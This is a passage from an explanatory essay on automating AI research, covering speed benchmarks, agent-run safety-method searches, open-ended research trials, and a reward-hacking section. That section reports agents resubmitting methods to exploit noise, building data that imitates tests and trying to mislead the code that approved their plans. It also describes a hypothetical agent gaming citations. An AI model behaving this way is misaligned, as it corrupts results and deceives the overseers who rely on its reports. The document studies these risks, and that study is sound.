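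| Writing the code | whether it runs and passes its tests | minutes to hours | a few dollars |
| Running it | a measurement | half an hour to several days | $1 to $50 for a small experiment |
| Interpreting the results | whether the conclusion survives more experiments or an expert's reading | hours to days | the extra experiments, or the expert's time |
| Judging their worth | other researchers | days for one expert, months for a conference | $2,400 for two days of an expert's time |

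Of the tasks in AI research, writing and running code are the most like Go, because a computer can check whether a program passes its tests and measure the result. But the measurement may not answer the research question. If a team tries its idea on ten hand-picked questions, the experiment can be useless even if the code is correct, and testing the code will not reveal the problem.

Reviewers of finished research also disagree a good deal. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) describe two trials, in 2014 and 2021, in which the AI conference NeurIPS had two committees review the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have failed a second review. These figures imply that each committee accepted about a quarter of the papers. If each had picked a quarter at random,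 they would have disagreed on 37.5% of the papers, so they agreed more than they would have by chance, but not by a wide margin.

A program can learn from a referee that makes random mistakes, as in the stone-taking game, but it needs many more results. The extra results add little to the total cost at two cents a game, but a great deal at $2,400 a review. However, an expert's review contains more information than a win or a loss, because the expert can explain which part of the work failed.

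### Work with a quick score

Whenever Anthropic releases a model, it gives the model code that trains a small AI system and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. The model rewrites the code, times it and tries again. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast on average. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. Anthropic estimates that a skilled person would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

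Anthropic reported these figures itself and warns in a footnote against reading them as real-world training speedups. The size of the speedup depends on how much waste the starting code contains. If the code leaves a chip idle nine-tenths of the time, removing the waste makes it ten times as fast, while the same skill would produce no speedup on code with no waste. The comparison between models is more informative, since each faced the same task. The task is also about as close to a game as research gets, with fixed rules, an undisputed score and a result as soon as the code has run.

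Anthropic's essay also describes an experiment on a question from AI safety, whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The strong model is trained on the weak model's answers, and the score is how much of the gap it closes between the weak model's accuracy and the accuracy it would reach if trained on correct answers. If those accuracies are 60% and 80%, for example, a strong model that reaches 64.6% has recovered 23% of the gap, and one that reaches 79.4% has recovered 97%. Two human researchers recovered about 23% in roughly a week. A group of Claude agents recovered 97% in 800 combined hours, using about $18,000 of computing. The agents designed every experiment, but people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the result did not transfer cleanly to models of the size Anthropic sells.

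Chen and colleagues tried the same approach on a wider range of problems. They chose ten kinds of bad behaviour in language models that researchers already have tests for, such as deception, flattery and giving in to harmful requests. For each one, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Two of the three researchers work at Anthropic, so the figures again come largely from the laboratory itself, although the team has published its code.

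An agent began each attempt by reading a survey of earlier work and the scores so far. It then proposed a training method and wrote a short paper on it before it had results, so that it could not invent a justification afterwards. Another copy of Claude checked the code for rule-breaking. The method then trained a small open model for about 30 minutes on one chip, and a separate program scored the model and shared the result with all five agents.

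Chen and colleagues designed the score to be hard to game:

share of gap closed = (new score − old score) / (perfect score − old score)

The agents tried to close as much as possible of the gap between a model's original behaviour and perfect behaviour. For example, a model that goes from being honest 40% of the time to 70% has closed half the gap. The score was the geometric mean of the share closed on three to five tests of the same behaviour, so a method that brought no improvement on one test scored 0 overall. Shares of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.05 have an ordinary average of 0.32 but a geometric mean (the cube root of their product) of 0.22. A method also failed if it made the model clearly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

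For all ten behaviours, the top-ranked method also improved the model on a test the agents had never seen. The methods the team chose for further testing kept their gains on models up to 4.7 times as large. When agents optimised a single test instead of several, the improvement did not generalise.

The team also collected 30 ideas from 28 people with experience in AI safety, who had up to eight hours each. The ideas covered seven of the ten behaviours, and on all seven the agents' best method beat the best human idea, after an average of 6.4 hours. Chen and colleagues decline to call this a direct comparison because the people had one attempt and could not revise it. The agents' result was also the best of about 150 noisy scores, so it is biased upward. If 150 methods were all truly worth 0.20 and the scoring had a typical error of 0.03, the highest score would still be about 0.28.

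Still, a scored attempt cost only about $7, including the chip. That is several hundred times as much as a game of Go but far less than a review by an expert. The estimate assumes that all five agents worked for the full 48 hours, so that 150 attempts took 240 hours of agent time, at about $6 per attempt.

The team ran 30 searches that each began with one of the human ideas and 30 in which the agents chose their own direction, and the two groups did about equally well. The agents seem to need little guidance on a problem that already has a score. But they didn't explore widely, and 98% of their methods against flattery were versions of one technique from the existing literature.

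One experiment came closer to a model improving its successor. Chen and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 5 an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet had most of Anthropic's usual safety training. Sonnet could create training data but not invent new training methods. In about 60 hours it tested more than 50 sets of data, and the best raised the model's score on an automated audit of the ten behaviours to 65%. The released version, which had Anthropic's full training, scores 72%. The audit covers only those ten behaviours, so the result doesn't show that Sonnet could replace the rest of the training.

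Eric Jang's experience with his own Go program is less formal, but it comes from outside the large laboratories. On the public page for his code, *AutoGo*, Jang writes that the project is mainly about automating the researcher, and that he chose Go because data is easy to get and results come quickly. He gave Claude a standard procedure of writing an experiment, running it, and reporting what it found and what remains unknown. In one request, he asked for ten experiments in a row, each planned using the results of the last, to get the best move predictions within a fixed compute limit.

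Older tuning programs could only search a list of settings that a person had drawn up, much as Samuel's program could only choose among the terms he gave it. Claude can change the code itself, for example after noticing that one layer of the network is barely learning. Jang says this improves performance a lot on a fixed measure. But a fixed measure can be slightly wrong for the purpose. His best program so far plays reasonably well but misjudges which groups of stones will live, and he blames the Tromp-Taylor rules, which make Go easy for a computer to score.

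### Questions without a score

Kirgis and colleagues used the same model as Chen's team, Claude Opus 4.8, but gave it research questions with no score. They took one question from each of two unpublished papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS. One paper was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them. The other was about detecting when a model that makes predictions from tables is given data unlike its training data. For each question, an agent had six days, $3,000 of model credit, rented chips and full web access. Those researchers, who had spent months on the same questions, then reviewed the agent's papers as they would conference submissions.

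The two papers received scores of 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. The agents did much better at the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired broken machines, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers without help, except that people fixed one bug in the software that ran the agents, gave each agent an extra day and asked it to rewrite its paper more clearly. Before the experiment, 9 of 11 collaborators expected the agents to get stuck on errors they could not resolve.

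The agents struggled to decide what to do. One had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. The other tried six approaches on small or artificial data sets and rejected them all within 14 hours. It then wrote a paper arguing that the kind of detector it was looking for could not work. Viet Nguyen, an author of the original paper, called this a "'proof by example' fallacy", since six failed attempts are little evidence that a seventh would fail. Both agents stopped with more than half of their credit for the model unspent.

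Copies of the model also served as reviewers and noticed many of the faults that the human experts later raised. They never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds of review. The two agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, but neither started again with a different approach. The agents also gave too much weight to an outside AI reviewer that had judged early drafts more favorably.

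Kirgis and colleagues point out that a reviewer able to recognise good research reliably could supply the outcome that research lacks, and a model could train against it. They can't tell whether their AI reviewers had that ability, because both papers under review deserved rejection. A reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as accurate, but a model would learn nothing by training against it.

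The evidence is thin. It covers two questions, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers and may have favoured their own approach. Some of the lead researchers disclose that they are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near. When the researchers repeated one question with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and different agent software, most of the same failures appeared. They could not test Claude Fable 5, a stronger model, because Anthropic limits its abilities in frontier AI research.

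Claude Opus 4.8 produced methods that beat experienced researchers' ideas in Chen's study, and papers that no conference would accept in Kirgis's. Chen's agents had a score, which probably explains much of the difference, but perhaps not all of it, because they also had about 150 attempts at a narrower problem, while Kirgis's agents had to write one good paper.

Jang reached a similar view from working with Claude every day. He told the Dwarkesh Podcast that the models he used carry out experiments very well but are poor at choosing the next question and abandoning dead ends. He once spent several experiments re-searching old positions to get better training data, then decided it wasn't worth the trouble and moved to another line of work. The models did not seem able to step back in this way. He also had to spot some faults in the system himself before Claude could find their causes. He thinks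 newer models may do better.

To try to measure this kind of judgement, Anthropic collected 129 moments when its researchers took a wrong turn while working with Claude, and asked various models what they would have done next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, then compared each model's suggestion with the researcher's choice. The best model of November 2025 won 51% of these comparisons, and the best of April 2026 won 64%.

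However, the researcher's choice was poor in all of these cases. In 127 other moments where the researcher had chosen well, the models' suggestions won only about 20% of the time. If these rates hold in general, the model's suggestion would beat the researcher's more than half the time only if researchers chose badly more than about 68% of the time (0.64 × 0.68 + 0.20 × 0.32 = 0.50). The improvement between models is evidence that judgement can get better, but the test doesn't show that a model's judgement is as good as a researcher's.

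### Silver and Sutton on experience

David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo and AlphaZero, thinks that AI should rely much less on what people already know. He and Richard Sutton argued for this in a 2025 paper, *Welcome to the Era of Experience*. According to The Decoder's *Deepmind veteran David Silver raises $1B seed round*, they predict that agents will gain superhuman abilities by learning mainly from experience, adapting to their surroundings over months or years. In a *Wired* interview, quoted in Portuguese in Folha de Pernambuco's *Quem é David Silver, cientista por trás de nova aposta bilionária*, Silver compares human data to a fossil fuel that offered an amazing shortcut, and systems that learn for themselves to renewable energy.

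The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A system that learns mostly from human data is limited by what people know.
2. A system that acts and observes the results receives information that nobody has written down.
3. It can keep collecting such information for as long as it runs, so experience will eventually far outweigh human data.
4. Systems that learn mainly from experience will therefore surpass human abilities.

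The best evidence for this comes from Go, where AlphaGo Zero took less than a day to overtake the same kind of network trained on human games. But human data does not always limit a system. Language models that began with human text already outperform people at some tasks, such as Anthropic's speed test. Human data can also make learning from experience possible, as it seems to have done for AlphaStar.

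Acting in the world can reveal facts that running programs in a closed system can't, such as how a drug affects patients, but those facts arrive slowly. One of Kirgis's projects took as long as 13,000 games of Go played one after another on a single chip. AlphaGo Zero's shorter training run used 4.9 million games. The same number of six-day research projects, at $3,000 each, would cost about $15 billion, not counting the cost of reviewing the papers. A language model starts with far more knowledge than AlphaGo Zero did and might need only a small fraction of that number of projects, but nobody knows how small.

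Silver and Sutton's answer involves world models, which are simulations that let an agent predict the consequences of its actions, as MuZero's learned model did. In research, such a model would predict an experiment's result before anyone ran it. Chen and colleagues propose training one so that agents use computation only on promising ideas. However, MuZero learned from a huge number of real games, and a model of research would need a similar supply of real results.

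Silver has left Google DeepMind to test his ideas at his London start-up, Ineffable Intelligence. The Decoder's *Google Deepmind pioneer David Silver departs to found AI startup* reports that he registered the company in November 2025 and wants to build an "endlessly learning superintelligence that self-discovers the foundations of all knowledge". By early 2026 he was raising about $1 billion at a valuation of about $4 billion before the new money, which would be the largest first funding round of any European start-up.

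*AlphaGo's David Silver puts his superintelligence bet on Google Cloud* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Ineffable Intelligence chose Google in June to supply its computing, on Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips. In September, *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders," hiring veterans from Google DeepMind* (Kahn, 2026) put the company's value at $5 billion. One of the six is Wojciech Czarnecki, the lead researcher behind the claim that cycles become rarer as players of games like Go improve. The news about Ineffable so far concerns money, chips and staff, so it adds only investors' confidence to the argument.

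### The reward problem

Experience only teaches an agent something useful if it can tell good results from bad ones. Silver's own successes all had a clear source for this, such as the rules of Go or, in AlphaProof, a proof checker. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, replied to Silver and Sutton in 2025 that nobody knows how to specify a safe reward for the kind of agent they describe. The general objection has these steps:

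1. Training makes an agent pursue whatever its reward measures.
2. For an open-ended goal, no measure matches what people want in every situation that the agent might bring about.
3. A capable agent will find situations in which the two differ.
4. Training a capable agent on such a reward will therefore produce behaviour that people don't want, and possibly behaviour that is dangerous.

Suppose a laboratory rewards an agent for how often other researchers cite its papers. This is better than having the agent grade itself, because the citations come from the real world. But a citation may take a year to arrive, and the agent could collect citations without producing the knowledge they were supposed to measure, by writing fashionable papers, flattering influential researchers or arranging for other agents to cite it.

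Chen and colleagues looked for this kind of cheating in their agents and found it in 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4%). In 26 cases the agent resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a higher score through random variation. In ten it built training data that imitated the test, and in eight it tried to mislead the program that approved its plans (some attempts fall into more than one group). Only one of the 39 reached the top three for its behaviour, and that was a lucky resubmission of a method that already worked.

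This evidence partly supports both sides. A few agents looked for ways around these scores even though they had not been training on them. But the hidden test, the requirement to improve on several tests at once and the checks on the code kept cheating from deciding any result. Chen and colleagues add that their agents were not trying very hard to escape detection, and that a more determined one might tamper with the scoring. The safeguards also depend on good tests. Kirgis and colleagues found no significant cheating in their study, where there was no simple score to exploit.

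An agent may also produce flawed research without intending to. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), by Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, argues that this is a risk even without sabotage by AI. Research on making AI safe includes vague tasks that people judge poorly, so results can look convincing and still contain serious errors that neither people nor AI reviewers notice. The laboratory would then be confident that its next model was safe when it was not, which is worse than a visible failure because nobody would know to stop.

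Human experts, and often the AI reviewers, could see the errors in Kirgis's two papers. This is only partly reassuring, because the experts had spent months on the same questions. When nobody has done the work before, a reviewer has much less to compare the result with. People could still correct faults in an agent's reward as they discover them, which suits agents that keep learning for years, but they have to notice the faults first.

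### How far checkable work goes

Much of this argument would matter less if research could speed up without better judgement. That is Anthropic's position, and its premises are these:

1. Most progress in AI comes from routine work: make something larger, see what breaks, fix it and try again.
2. AI can increasingly do that work, because it comes with measurable goals.
3. Setting the direction takes people less than a tenth of the total effort.
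4. Even if AI never learns to set directions well, each researcher will therefore direct far more work, and progress will speed up.

Anthropic reports that in the second quarter of 2026 its typical engineer merged 8 times as much code per day as in 2024. In a March 2026 poll of 130 staff, the median respondent estimated producing about 4 times as much with Mythos Preview as they would have without any AI. Anthropic says the first figure almost certainly overstates the gain and the second is probably somewhat too high.

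How much this speeds up research as a whole depends on the parts that stay slow. If human work still takes a fraction h of the original time and AI does the rest s times as fast, the whole project goes 1 / (h + (1 − h) / s) times as fast. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law.

| Share of the work that stays slow | The rest 10 times as fast | The rest 100 times as fast | The rest instant |
|---|---|---|---|
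| 5% | 6.9 times | 16.8 times | 20 times |
| 20% | 3.6 times | 4.8 times | 5 times |
| 50% | 1.8 times | 2.0 times | 2 times |

Research could go more than ten times as fast if setting directions takes less than a tenth of the effort and no other step stays slow, but some steps do. Anthropic reports that code review has already become a bottleneck because Claude writes code faster than people can read it. Experiments also take time to run on chips, however quickly an agent writes the code for them. If setting directions takes 5% of a project and waiting for experiments takes 30%, the whole project can go at most about three times as fast.

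Besides taking up time, poor judgement about which projects to run can cancel the gain from running more of them and raise the cost of review. Suppose one in four of a team's projects produces something useful. If AI lets the team run ten times as many projects, it gets ten times as many useful results, even if its choices are no better than before. This is the strongest point in Anthropic's favour. But if the AI also chooses the questions and only one project in 40 is useful, the gain disappears. At $2,400 a review, the cost of finding each useful project rises from $9,600 to $96,000, because someone has to review 40 projects instead of four.

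It is also uncertain whether routine work accounts for most progress. Anthropic argues that big ideas arrive years apart and most advances in between are incremental. Kirgis and colleagues accept that the skills they tested may not be the ones that hold progress back, and say they don't know how much work at the leading laboratories is open-ended. Anthropic is in a better position to know, but it has a commercial interest in the answer.

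Jang suggests training judgement itself on results that a computer can check. An agent would do research on a Go program, and the program's games against KataGo would show whether the research had worked. Alternatively, the agent could predict how much a change would improve the program and be rewarded for accuracy, which would also test whether it understands its own idea. Each result would take much more computation than a game of Go, since it might require training a new network, but no expert would have to judge it.

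The plan assumes that an agent that learns to do good research on Go will also do it well elsewhere. Jang, who offers to sell such training environments, expects the skills to transfer to fields like robotics and biology. The closest evidence is about whether research results transfer, rather than research skills, and it is mixed. The training methods that Chen's agents found kept working on larger models, but the method for supervising a stronger model did not carry over cleanly to the models Anthropic sells.
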